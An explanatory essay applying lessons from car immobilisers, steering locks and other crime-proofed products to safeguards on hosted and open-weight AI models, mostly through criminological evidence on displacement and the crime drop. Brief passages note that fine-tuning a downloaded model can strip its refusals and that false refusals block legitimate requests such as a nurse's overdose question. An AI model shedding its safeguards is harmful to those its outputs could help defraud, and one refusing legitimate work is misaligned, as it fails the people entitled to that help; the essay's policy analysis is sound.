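# What crime-proofed consumer products imply for secure-by-design AI releases

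## How product design can prevent crime, and what it means to release an AI model

Situational crime prevention reduces crime by changing the opportunities for it instead of changing offenders, often by redesigning products. Carmakers fit devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key, and phone makers let owners disable a stolen phone remotely. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something that at least looks similar when they build protections into a model, before or at release, to make it harder to use for fraud, hacking or abuse. How far lessons from these products apply to AI models depends on a few distinctions, most of which criminologists drew well before chatbots existed.

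The College of Policing (2022), the professional body for police in England and Wales, traces the approach to two theories. Rational choice theory holds that people decide whether and how to offend by weighing the reward against the risk. Routine activities theory holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to guard it. A designer can do little about the offender's motivation, but can make the crime harder, riskier or less rewarding.

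Milled coins are the textbook example of preventing crime through product design. People used to clip silver from the edges of coins, make new coins from the clippings and spend the clipped coin at face value. Near the end of the 17th century, mints began milling ridges into the edges to stop this, as Clarke and Newman recount in the introduction to *Designing Out Crime from Products and Systems* (2005). The ridges made the missing silver visible, so a clipper ran more risk in passing the coin and might find nobody willing to take it, even though the silver was no harder to cut.

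Other designs prevent crime in other ways. The electronic immobiliser, which disables a car's engine, works mainly by making theft take more effort, according to Rick Brown (2013) in *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, an Australian Institute of Criminology paper. The extra time a thief spends at the car also adds some risk, but Brown ranks that second. Remote disabling leaves phones just as easy to steal but makes them worth less to thieves on average, as Farrell and Tilley (2020) note in *Elegant security*.

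All of these measures are narrow. An immobiliser does not stop a thief who burgles the house for the key or brings a tow truck. Critics have long complained that this kind of prevention ignores the root causes of crime. Farrell and Tilley reprint the standard reply that society benefits from an immediate reduction anyway. That seems right, provided that the reduction is real and the crime has not simply moved.

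### Targets and tools

Clarke and Newman divide the products that feature in crime into targets and tools. Offenders steal or defraud a target product, such as cash, a car or jewellery. They use a tool product to do something else, as with a gun or a can of spray paint. (Some products are both. A phone is worth stealing and also handy for fraud.)

The best-known successes involve targets, such as coins, cars and phone service. In the United States, criminals "cloned" phones by copying a phone's identity so that somebody else paid for their calls. Cloning cost the phone companies more than $800 million in 1995, and Clarke and Newman report that the companies virtually eliminated it by modifying their software. The thieves were stealing service from the same companies that could fix the flaw.

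Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, borrows a three-way division from the criminologists Hayward and Maas: crimes with AI, crimes against AI, and crimes by AI. Crimes with AI use it as a tool for malicious ends and are, in Campedelli's words, "arguably most common". Crimes against AI, such as corrupting the data a model learns from, make the model a target. Crimes by AI are unlawful acts that no person told the system to commit, and the history of locks and coins offers little guidance on them.

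The difference between targets and tools matters partly because of who holds the product. A car's owner wants the immobiliser to work, and a thief has only a few minutes at the kerb to defeat it. Someone who wants to misuse a tool usually has it legitimately and can work in private for as long as it takes to get round the safeguard.

The other is coverage. A protected car stays protected even if the cars around it are not, but a protected tool prevents nothing if the offender can pick up an unprotected one instead. Protection therefore has to be judged across the stock in use, meaning all the units in circulation, protected and unprotected, from which an offender can choose. The benefit grows roughly one car at a time for cars, but for tools it may stay small until the unprotected ones are scarce, noticeably worse or inconvenient to get.

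That last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because many offenders will not go to much trouble. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which investigated cybercriminals' use of generative AI, found that uptake has been piecemeal so far. It concluded that guardrails put significant economic barriers in the way of doing harm at scale, but do not deter motivated attackers, who have the time and skill to work around them or retrain a model. This suggests that AI safeguards work mostly by increasing the effort that misuse takes, and mostly against less determined offenders.

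### Where the crime goes

The usual first objection to preventing crime through design is displacement, where blocking one way of committing a crime moves crime to another target, method, place or type. But crime also sometimes falls beyond the things a measure protects, which is called diffusion of benefits. For example, a thief who cannot tell which cars on a street have a hidden tracker may leave all of them alone.

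The most cited count comes from Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They found 102 evaluations of situational measures that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion, with 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

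This is good evidence against the idea that crime always moves, but weaker evidence about any particular product. Two reviewers coded each observation by whether the data were "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, which explains the coding, advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. The percentages count observations and don't measure how many crimes moved. They also cover all kinds of situational measures. The average may understate displacement for tools that are easy to swap, because a fraudster refused by one AI model may only have to open another, while a burglar facing a better-lit street has to find another street. Phone cloning is an encouraging case, since other kinds of phone fraud rose only modestly when it ended.

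Brown accepts some displacement if the total falls, but thinks that ideally the risk should not shift towards people who are less able to absorb a loss.

### The arms race

A safeguard that works at first may stop working. Steering column locks reduced car theft at first, but the effect wore off as thieves learned to beat them. Brown describes most twentieth-century car security devices as either ineffective from the start or effective only until thieves found a way around them. This is usually called an arms race. The British crime-prevention researcher Paul Ekblom calls it co-evolution, and describes the stock of knowledge about what works as "a wasting asset" in the introduction to a later book, *Design Against Crime*.

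Brown, drawing on Ekblom, recommends that standards specify performance, such as how many minutes a lock must withstand attack, and leave the construction open. Makers then arrive at different solutions, so a thief who has defeated one has not defeated them all. Brown also wants security that makers can upgrade during the product's life, which is awkward for a steering lock, easy for some AI models and impossible for others.

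### What regulators mean by "secure by design"

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applied a similar idea to software when it created its Secure by Design project in April 2023. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, the project was meant to shift the burden of security from users to technology companies by voluntary means. More than 250 companies signed its pledge to make progress in areas such as default passwords, multifactor authentication and security patches. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* commits them to a good-faith effort over one year and is not legally binding.

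The programme has since lost momentum. Its two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in 2025. Bridget Bean, then the acting director, told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches would evolve but that its commitment to the principles was "steadfast". On November 9, 2026, Lord and Zabierek launched a nonprofit to carry on the argument. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that responsibility should rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which means the makers of software.

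They point to cars and aviation as industries that made this shift. Jen Easterly made a similar comparison when she was CISA's director, likening secure software to the seatbelts and crumple zones of the 1960s in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*. The comparison is fair when asking who should pay, but car theft is a better one when asking whether the protection lasts, because thieves, unlike crashes, adapt to safeguards.

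Britain went further for household gadgets, introducing two pieces of legislation in 2023 meant to make products such as smart speakers and doorbells secure by design, as Bowers and Johnson describe in *Facing the Future of Crime*. For AI it began with a code of practice. A European standard, EN 304 223, followed, which the European telecommunications standards body ETSI (2026) announced on January 14. It is based on the UK code and on guidelines that CISA wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK. The standard contains 13 principles covering five stages of a system's life, from design to end of life. Estonia's standards body, EVS, has already adopted it, and its catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists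 no directive or regulation that the standard serves.

ETSI is concerned with attacks on the AI system, such as data poisoning (slipping bad examples into what a model learns from) and manipulation of the model. The catalogue entry's scope note explicitly describes "AI security" here as a subset of cybersecurity. People use "secure by design" interchangeably for a maker protecting its product from attackers and for a maker protecting everyone else from what people do with the product. A model could meet every requirement of the first kind and still write letters for a fraudster.

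The two senses of "secure by design" sometimes overlap. If an intruder steals a model from its maker's servers, the stolen copy lacks any protections that ran on those servers. And a user who tricks a model into ignoring its rules is attacking the product in order to harm someone else. But most of the official texts are about protecting products from attack, while most of the public worry about AI misuse is about people using products to harm others, and crime-proof products are relevant to that second problem.

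### What a release is

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that are set during training. Developers can release a model in two main ways. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's servers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface.

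The provider of a hosted model can still control it after release. It can retrain the model or add a separate model (a classifier) to block dangerous requests. It can also close an account, limit a capability to vetted users or withdraw the model. Changes to the model or its safeguards reach every user at once. When immobilisers were introduced, carmakers had no such way to change the cars already on the road.

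The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but the old file still works. Anyone with the skill and some computing power can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on a small set of examples, which can undo its tendency to refuse. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested models with prompts for each stage of a crime and scored how useful their answers were over several turns of conversation. Safeguards made a significant difference, and "uncensored" models, which refuse less, gave more usable help. Even so, the help was limited. That finding dates from February, but by November Zabierek and Lord were describing AI that finds flaws left in shipping software for years and develops ways to exploit them.

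Whether a model is hosted or open does not by itself determine how safe it is. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, a report of a discussion on the subject, describes how people quickly began abusing early open versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It also records worries about how little outsiders can see of closed commercial tools. The participants agreed that neither self-regulation nor a ban on open development would be enough, and favoured a combination of filtering the training data, restricting harmful prompts and moderating outputs. Only the effects of filtering the training data remain in the model file when a developer publishes it. The other two safeguards can run on a provider's servers, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them off.

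### Six questions to ask of any safeguard

Brown drew eight lessons from the immobiliser for governments considering regulating other products. They should be clear about the problem, decide whether regulation is needed at all, make sure the design works, keep it convenient, accept some displacement of crime, expect the effect to take time, monitor it for years, and check that the gains exceed the costs. Most of the six questions below adapt those lessons to painkillers and AI models as well as cars. The question about targets and tools comes from Clarke and Newman.

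1. Is the product a target or a tool? This settles whether the person holding it wants the safeguard to work.

2. Is the protection built in, and on by default? Brown cites a British study from 1979 in which researchers tried the doors, boots and windows of parked cars in Plymouth before, during and after a publicity campaign, 1,000 cars each time. Before it 19 percent were insecure, and afterwards 19.2 percent. About half of the insecure cars simply had an unlocked door. Protection that depends on people remembering it will have gaps of about that size.

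3. How much of the stock in use does it cover, and how fast does that share grow? Brown contrasts mobile phones, which people often replaced every year, with kitchen knives, which they hardly ever replace. A published model file does not wear out at all, although people may lose interest in it once better ones exist.

4. Can someone remove the protection after sale, and can the maker repair it? McCardle, Storer and colleagues, in *Offending Users*, a study of theft-resistant phone designs, include in their list of desirable features that protection should not be easy to remove or hack. Repair is the other half. It includes retrofits, meaning safeguards that somebody adds to units already sold.

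5. What does it cost lawful users? The cost may be money, or it may be nuisance. Among the faults that Brown warns against is security that malfunctions and locks out the legitimate owner. The AI equivalent is the false refusal, where a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

6. Where does the harm go instead, and who pays? Part of this is displacement. The rest is the bill for the safeguard, and for the crime when there is no safeguard, which often lands on people who neither made the product nor bought it.

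## Car immobilisers and the fall in car theft

Cars are probably the best-studied crime-proofed product. The first safeguard to reduce car theft was a mechanical one, the steering column lock. It holds the steering fast once the driver takes out the key, so a thief who starts the engine still cannot steer. West German makers began fitting it in 1961, and British and American makers around 1970. The rules in all three countries also allowed other devices, such as a gearbox lock, but nearly every maker chose the steering lock.

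### Steering locks on every car, or only on new ones

West Germany applied its rule to existing vehicles as well as new ones, so by the end of June 1962 every car, and every motorcycle that could do 25 kilometres an hour, had to have a lock. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that vehicle thefts were 20 percent lower in 1963 than in 1960, and that the theft rate per registered vehicle went on falling for six years. Researchers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had earlier put the fall in car thefts at 63 percent. Webb explains that this was a mistake, because the German police total included motorcycles in 1960 but not in 1963.

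Britain relied on a voluntary agreement between the Home Office and the carmakers, which put locks on all new cars from January 1971 but did not cover older ones. The locks protected the new cars, whose share of stolen vehicles fell from 20.9 percent in 1969, the last year before the locks came in, to 5.1 percent in 1973. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled over the same period, and thieves took 42 percent more vehicles overall. Only 37 percent of cars in London had a lock by 1973, so a thief who found one could try another car.

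The German and British locks differed, which complicates the comparison. German makers had to submit theirs to a central testing facility. Britain had no such testing, and the Metropolitan Police reported in 1971 that its officers could overcome many of the locks when they moved illegally parked cars. The difference in which cars had to have locks still looks more important, given how sharply British thefts shifted from new cars to old ones.

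Researchers disagree about how long the locks went on working. Webb thinks the benefit lasted, because the German theft rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles kept dropping through the 1970s. Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles soared over the same period, and their locks were probably easier to break. (Moped theft then collapsed after Germany made riders wear helmets, presumably because a thief without one now stood out. The thieves did not go back to cars.)

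The British evidence on steering locks is less favourable. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a Home Office report, cites interviews with car thieves in Greater Manchester in 1992. A fifth said they could get into a car and drive away within 30 seconds, and another 18 percent said it took them up to a minute. Most British cars had steering locks by then, and vehicle theft was close to its peak. The locks seem to have put off casual thieves for a while. From the late 1970s a growing share of stolen cars were never returned to their owners, which suggests theft for profit.

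### How an immobiliser works

Thieves without a key used to start cars by "hot-wiring" them, which means bypassing the ignition switch. An electronic immobiliser keeps the engine from starting even when the switch is bypassed. In the most common design, as Brown describes it, a small transponder in the key sends a weak radio signal carrying an encrypted code to a receiver near the ignition lock. The immobiliser disengages only if the code is correct. Otherwise, two or more of the circuits that the engine needs, such as those for the ignition and the fuel pump, stay off. Taking out the key arms the device, so drivers have nothing to remember, and many don't know that they have one.

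Immobilisers differ a good deal in their design and results. In *Engine Immobilisers*, a 2001 study for Australia's National Motor Vehicle Theft Reduction Council, Potter and Thomas sorted the country's cars by the type of immobiliser the maker had fitted. Some keys sent a code that a thief could copy. Some systems had a "timed override", which switched the immobiliser off between 30 minutes and two hours after a failed attempt to start the car.

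Among cars built after 1991, those with encrypted transponders and no override had 23.4 thefts per 10,000 registered cars in 2000, compared with 47.8 for cars with no immobiliser. Cars with an encrypted remote control and a timed override had a higher rate than either, at 63.0.

That last figure partly reflects young joyriders' preference for Holden Commodores and related models, which made up nearly all the cars in the group. Toyota sold a rebadged Commodore, the Lexcen, with the same security, and in one generation the Lexcen had 51 thefts per 10,000 against 80 for the Commodore. Still, cars whose immobilisers fell short of the Australian standard did no better as a group than cars without one (52.8 thefts per 10,000 against 47.8). A rule that only requires an immobiliser, without setting a standard for it, could therefore achieve very little.

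### How immobilisers became compulsory

The Home Office spent much of the 1980s trying to persuade carmakers to improve security. In 1985 two of its researchers argued that makers could do so markedly, at fairly low cost and with no inconvenience to drivers. Gloria Laycock, who worked in the Home Office's police research group, writes in a chapter of Maxfield and Clarke's *Understanding and Preventing Car Theft* that after several attempts at persuasion failed, the government tried to embarrass the carmakers instead.

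In 1992, with vehicle crime at record levels, the Home Secretary called car makers to a meeting and threatened to name those whose models had high theft rates. The Home Office then published Houghton's *Car Theft in England and Wales* (1992), a Car Theft Index that ranked models by risk of theft. Buyers could now compare cars on security, and Laycock thinks this made security a marketing issue for the makers.

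It is hard to say how much the index achieved by itself, because European law followed soon afterwards. By 1996 immobilisers were standard on 95 percent of new British-made models and 74 percent of imported ones, but makers already knew a legal deadline was coming. Morgan and colleagues note that small cars, which made up about 60 percent of the vehicles on British roads, did not widely have immobilisers until around 1997. Publicity seems to have led makers to fit them to more expensive cars first.

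The European Commission adopted the immobiliser law, *Commission Directive 95/56/EC*, on November 8, 1995. From January 1, 1997, member states could no longer give European approval to a new type of car without a compliant immobiliser. From October 1, 1998, the requirement applied to every new car. Cars already on the road were exempt.

The directive also set performance standards for anti-theft devices, much as Brown recommends. A thief must not be able to defeat the car's locking device quickly and discreetly with cheap, easily hidden tools. An electronic lock must have at least 50,000 possible codes. It must also either change its code after each use or be slow enough that trying the codes one by one would take at least ten days.

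The United States never required immobilisers by law, so Hyundai and Kia could keep selling cars there without them. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) compare how the device spread with and without a legal requirement. It reached both the American and European markets around 1990. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. Twenty years after the device was introduced, almost 90 percent of all Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third of American cars.

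Morgan and colleagues used these differences in timing as a test. For seven places, they estimated the year in which half of all vehicles had an immobiliser, then looked at police figures for vehicle theft before and after that year.

| Place | Rule for new cars | Half of vehicles protected (estimate) | Change in thefts, five years before | Change in thefts, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
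| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | none | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts had been moving in different directions, and then fell by 34 to 46 percent everywhere once half the vehicles had the device. Two of the dates for reaching half are doubtful, which weakens this evidence. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that about a third of cars in the United States had immobilisers around 2010, which does not fit with half in 2006. For Australia, Potter and Thomas's theft counts and rates imply that only about a quarter of vehicles outside Western Australia had a factory-fitted immobiliser at the end of 2000. Immobilisers that owners had added themselves would raise that figure,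 though probably not to half. If the dates are wrong, the 50 percent threshold is partly a product of the estimates. National totals also cannot separate the immobiliser's effect from whatever else was reducing theft at the time.

### The Dutch study

Comparing cars with and without immobilisers does not settle the matter either, because cars with them are newer and tend to have better door locks, and their owners may park them in safer streets. The European deadline makes a fairer comparison possible because it required immobilisers based on when a car was built, regardless of how attractive it was to thieves. Other kinds of car security spread gradually over the same years, so a sudden drop in theft rates from one build year to the next would suggest that immobilisers were responsible.

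Van Ours and Vollaard obtained records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. They chose 24 models, from the Renault Twingo to the Mercedes E-class, that were on sale both before and after the immobiliser became standard. They left out cases such as the Peugeot 205, whose successor arrived together with the immobiliser, because either the device or the new design could have changed the theft rate. For each model they found the year, between 1995 and 1998, in which the immobiliser became standard, and compared cars built up to ten years before that point with cars built up to ten years after it. This gave 3,597 combinations of model, age and calendar year, each with its own theft rate.

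Their main equation is

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with a standard immobiliser) + calendar year + age + model + year of manufacture

The last four terms are adjustments. The calendar-year term accounts for anything that affected all cars at once, such as the opening of new markets for stolen cars in eastern Europe. The age and model terms allow for thieves' preferences, and the year-of-manufacture term allows for gradual improvement in other security. The effect of the immobiliser, β, can still be separated from that gradual improvement because different models received immobilisers in different years.

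β came out at −0.72, which van Ours and Vollaard read as a 72 percent fall in the risk of theft for a car with the device. Some of that theft had moved. Once protected cars of a model were on the market, the unprotected ones became about 26 percent more likely to disappear. Subtracting one from the other leaves a net fall of 46 percent. A graph of the 11 models that allowed a direct before-and-after comparison gave rounder numbers: a gross fall of about 75 percent, about 25 points lost to older cars, and a net fall of about 50 percent.

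These percentages are somewhat too large. The equation uses natural logarithms, where a coefficient approximates a percentage change only when it is small. A coefficient of −0.72 multiplies the theft rate by e^−0.72, or 0.49, which is a fall of 51 percent. The net figure of −0.46 becomes a fall of 37 percent. The raw averages, which don't adjust for age, are consistent with a large fall: 1.87 thefts a year per 1,000 cars with the device and 3.89 without it, a gap of 52 percent. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, reports a net fall of 40 percent, and the conversion may be part of the reason for the lower figure. About two-fifths is the safer estimate of the net fall.

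The estimate of displacement is also imprecise. Its standard error is 13 points, so the true rise in thefts of older cars could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The subtraction is also rough because the extra thefts are from a group of old cars that shrinks every year. Van Ours and Vollaard looked for displacement to motorcycles and found that motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995.

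The immobiliser gave the most protection to the cars least likely to attract professional thieves. On the converted figures, theft fell by about half for city cars and other small cars, by a little over a quarter for compact and mid-size cars, and by perhaps 15 percent for executive cars, a fall too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators likewise said that joyriders and people stranded after a night out gave up more readily than professionals who stole cars to sell.

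*The effectiveness of vehicle security devices* (Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley, 2011) reports far larger effects, using the British Crime Survey, which asks households about their experience of crime. Cars with central locking and an immobiliser, and often an alarm, were up to 25 times less likely to be stolen than cars with no security. But the method compares different cars with different owners, without the break that the Dutch study exploits. It also depends on people knowing what security their car has. In the 2006/07 survey, respondents reported an immobiliser in 46 percent of cars, but the true share must have been at least 70 percent, judging by the age of the cars on the road.

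### What it cost to prevent one theft

A Dutch car without an immobiliser had about a 0.5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year and stayed on the road for about 14.5 years. An immobiliser cost no more than 50 euros to build in, according to the Dutch body that certifies vehicle security. With a net fall in theft of 46 percent, each immobiliser prevents 0.005 × 0.46 × 14.5 = 0.033 thefts over the life of the car. That is one theft for every 30 cars, or at most about 1,500 euros per theft prevented.

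The published version's answer is 34 cars, or 1,700 euros, which is what the same calculation gives with a fall of 40 percent.

Van Ours and Vollaard compare this with three estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society: about 5,000 euros from a study that asked people what they would pay to avoid one, 6,600 from a Home Office study, and 12,000 from American jury awards. By these estimates, the device's benefits were roughly three to seven times its cost. On the lowest estimate, they would have covered its cost as long as the annual risk of theft was above about 0.17 percent.

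Returns also diminish quickly. Cars that already had an immobiliser had an annual theft risk of about 0.19 percent, so a second device with the same price and effect would barely have broken even.

Buyers presumably paid the immobiliser's 50 euro cost in the price of the car, and they got most of the benefit. The case for a law was that few owners added protection themselves. In a 2005 survey, almost 90 percent of Dutch car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car, and at most a tenth of older used cars on sale in 2012 had an immobiliser. Van Ours and Vollaard attribute this to people neglecting rare events. The textbook reason for regulating would have been that one owner's immobiliser also protected other people's cars, but they found little sign of this.

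Brown instead compares theft to pollution, because makers produce desirable goods that are easy to steal and taxpayers pay for the police and the courts. Both arguments lead to the same rule, but in the Dutch argument it mainly protects car owners from their own neglect, while in Brown's it shifts those costs from the public to the makers.

### Australia and the retrofit

Australia made immobilisers compulsory on new cars in July 2001, but Western Australia had already gone further. Its theft rate was well above the national average in the mid-1990s, and the public was concerned about deaths and injuries in police chases. In 1997 the state began offering owners 30 Australian dollars towards an immobiliser. Take-up slowed, and from July 1999 the state required one on new cars and on any used car less than 25 years old when it changed hands.

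That clause got immobilisers into old cars far faster than scrapping would have removed those cars from the road. The number of vehicles without an immobiliser in Western Australia fell 21 percent during 2000, from about 840,000 to 662,000.

The retrofits worked, though less well than factory-fitted immobilisers. Potter and Thomas found that in 2000, vehicles that had an immobiliser only because of the scheme had 73.8 thefts per 10,000, against 109.9 for vehicles that still had none. Both groups averaged about 15 years old, so age does not explain the gap. The researchers had to assume that every car sold since mid-1999 complied with the scheme, and newspapers reported some botched installations. Cars with a factory-fitted device that met the Australian standard had 28.7 thefts per 10,000, but they were also much newer.

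Vehicle thefts in Western Australia had been falling since April 1998, while every other state reported an increase. Morgan and colleagues are cautious about this, because the state's thefts may have started falling as early as 1995. They think the more informative difference is how long the fall took. Thefts in Western Australia had dropped 64 percent from their peak by 2009, while Australia as a whole did not reach a 62 percent drop until 2013. By 2008 the cars most often stolen in Western Australia were less than five years old. In the country as a whole they were 15 to 19 years old, because thieves could still find cars of that age without immobilisers.

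CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of crime programmes, rates immobilisers "Effective" based only on Potter and Thomas's study. According to the entry, the study did not deal with cases where thefts were already falling, or with thieves who moved on to unprotected cars. The comparison between cars with and without immobilisers has the weakness that the Dutch design was meant to avoid.

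A later Australian study is harder to interpret. According to Brown, Kriven and Ziersch compared the ages of cars stolen in 2000 and 2004. Theft rates fell more than average for cars under three years old, as expected if the 2001 rule was working, and some theft appeared to move to cars aged six to nine. But rates also fell for cars aged 10 to 13, built long before the rule, and in that case theft seemed to move to cars aged 19 or older.

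Kriven and Ziersch suggested two explanations, a new restriction on reusing the identity numbers of written-off cars and the early fitting of immobilisers to some models. The second fits the dates fairly well, since Ford and Holden introduced immobilisers on their best-selling models in 1992, and those cars were 12 years old in 2004. But those immobilisers were mostly the weaker designs with timed overrides, so I would not rely on that explanation alone.

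The national total doesn't show that the displaced thefts moved to older cars. Drivers who could afford a new car in 1999 got an immobiliser, while those with a ten-year-old car became more likely to have it stolen. Brown points out that owners of low-value cars are also less likely to have insurance against theft. Home Office researchers suggested cheaper mechanical immobilisers for old cars in high-crime areas. Western Australia's rule dealt with the problem more directly, but it made people buying second-hand cars pay part of the cost.

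### Theft without the key

Some thieves who could not start a car without its key stole the key. Besides burgling houses, they took keys from showrooms and from jackets in restaurants, according to reports cited by Van Ours and Vollaard. In South Australia in 2000, thieves had the keys in at least 54 of 251 thefts of one group of immobilised cars. In 27 of the 54 they had broken into the victim's home or business, and in six they had assaulted the victim. Morgan and colleagues count this as a real harm of the immobiliser, since it pushed some of the remaining offenders towards burglary and robbery. Only a minority of thieves seem to have switched to these crimes, though.

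Immobilisers were hard to defeat for about ten years. Then, according to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. Carmakers meanwhile gave thieves another opening by selling cars that unlock and start when the key is nearby. Thieves with the right equipment can start a car parked on the drive by relaying the signal from a key inside the house.

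In 2016 Morgan and colleagues already knew that equipment for beating immobilisers was on sale, and wondered why so few thieves used it. They thought there might be fewer thieves, or that the price and the planning might put off opportunists. Their biggest worry was that word might not yet have spread. Police figures for England and Wales had just shown a 3 percent rise in vehicle theft, the first in two decades, although most of it came from scooters and motorcycles, which thieves can carry off without having to disable the immobiliser.

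Vehicle theft continued to rise. *Rise in vehicle thefts in London* (Grimond, 2023) reports that police in England and Wales recorded 132,000 vehicle thefts in the year to June 2023, and the Metropolitan Police's share was up 10 percent on the year before. More recently, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that vehicle-related theft, a broader category that includes thefts from vehicles and attempts, fell by 13 percent to about 649,000 incidents in the year to June 2025. The ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) reports no significant change in theft as a whole in the year to March 2026.

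The British government's response has been limited. British Progress, a policy group, complained in 2026 that three national agencies dealing with vehicle crime shared only hundreds of thousands of pounds of public money, and that one depended on about £2 million from private partners. The government's plan for a National Police Service, published in January 2026, did not mention vehicle theft.

The fall in car theft has reversed more sharply in Australia. In Victoria, thieves took 25,153 cars in 2024, 41 percent more than the year before and the most in over two decades. The figures come from *How to pick the best steering wheel lock for your car* (2025), a guide from RACV, the state's motoring club.

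## Did better security cause the wider fall in crime?

Car theft was one of many crimes that fell from the 1990s onwards. In England and Wales, crimes against households, such as burglary and vehicle theft, peaked in 1993 and were 64 percent lower by 2012. Violent crime fell 56 percent from its own peak. In the United States, violence fell 70 percent between 1993 and 2011. Crime fell similarly in most rich countries after decades of increases, and almost no criminologist had predicted it.

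Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni, in *Why did Crime Drop?*, argue that crime fell mainly because of more and better security, which they call the security hypothesis. Clarke and Newman had suggested something similar in a 2006 book on terrorism, noting that the countries with falling crime had all invested heavily in security over the previous 25 years. If the hypothesis is right, immobilisers prevented much more than car theft, and making theft harder may even have reduced violence.

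### Seventeen explanations and four tests

Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni tested 17 explanations from the academic literature against four requirements. An explanation has to work in more than one country and be compatible with the decades of rising crime before the fall. It also has to allow for the crimes that rose while others fell, chiefly phone theft and internet crime, and for crimes falling at different times and speeds within and between countries.

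Most of the well-known American explanations do badly. The United States locked up more and more people for years before crime fell, and Canada's crime fell at about the same time without a similar rise in imprisonment. Another theory is that legalising abortion in 1973 reduced the number of children likely to become offenders, but that should have reduced phone theft too. Of the 17 explanations, only security passed all four tests. One failed a single test but had little evidence behind it, four failed two, ten failed three, and one failed all four.

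The security hypothesis can pass these tests more easily than its rivals can, though. It deals with each crime separately, so its supporters can attribute any rise to new opportunities and any fall to better protection. It is hard to think of a mixture of rises and falls that would fail the last two tests. The phone theft test is also too hard for explanations based on a fall in the number of offenders to pass. Phones went from rare to nearly universal in these years, so phone theft could have risen even if the number of thieves had halved. Several causes may also have worked together, in which case no single cause has to explain every country and every crime. Farrell and his co-authors accept that the tests are imperfect and that passing them is not enough, so the case for security depends on more direct evidence.

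### Data signatures

Much of that evidence consists of "data signatures", detailed patterns in crime figures that would be expected if security was responsible but not under other explanations. If thieves were struggling with newer cars, for example, the average age of stolen cars should rise. It did in England and Wales, Australia and the Netherlands.

If better security caused the fall, joyriders should also have given up sooner than professionals. In England and Wales, thefts in which the owner got the car back fell 76 percent between 1995 and 2001, while thefts in which the car disappeared for good fell 44 percent. Thieves forced a door or lock in 65 percent of vehicle thefts in 1995, and a decline in this method accounted for most of the fall that followed. Thefts through a broken window did not start falling until after 1997. Better door locks would produce that pattern, but an ageing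 population or more police probably would not.

*Attempted Crime and the Crime Drop* (Farrell, 2016) adds evidence from failed attempts. Completed burglaries in England and Wales fell 21 percent between 1993 and 1997, but attempts fell only 2.1 percent. Farrell argues that burglars kept trying and failing for a few years, then gave up. If there had simply been fewer burglars, attempts should have fallen along with completed burglaries. The gap for vehicle crime is less convincing because the changes were small and the survey then covered only every other year. Completed thefts of and from vehicles fell 4 percent between 1993 and 1995, while attempts rose 3 percent.

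Some offenders also credit security. Morgan and colleagues cite Brown's 2012 survey of nearly a thousand offenders, in which better security was the most common single explanation for the fall in crime. Only 15 percent mentioned it, however, because most had no explanation.

Signatures are good evidence that security changed how thieves worked. They are much weaker evidence of how much of the fall it caused, because other things could have been reducing theft at the same time.

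### Burglary in England and Wales

Burglary is the best test of the hypothesis outside car crime. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) used 16 rounds of the Crime Survey for England and Wales, formerly the British Crime Survey. The survey asks burglary victims what security their home had when it was burgled, and asks a sample of other households what security they have now. The researchers set out five changes they would expect if better security had caused the fall in burglary, then looked for each.

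| Expected change | What the survey showed |
|---|---|
| More homes have security | Homes with window locks rose from just under 50% in 1992 to 87% in 2009/10 |
| Fewer homes have none, and those homes become relatively riskier | Homes with none fell from 17.7% to 4.9%, and their risk went from twice the average to nearly eight times |
| More homes have effective combinations | Homes with both window and door locks, with or without other devices, rose by 60% |
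| The devices work better | Protection from the common combinations rose, except where they included an alarm |
| Forced burglaries fall much more than unforced ones | Forced entries fell from 31 to 7 per 1,000 households between 1993 and 2006/07, while unforced entries stayed at 7 |

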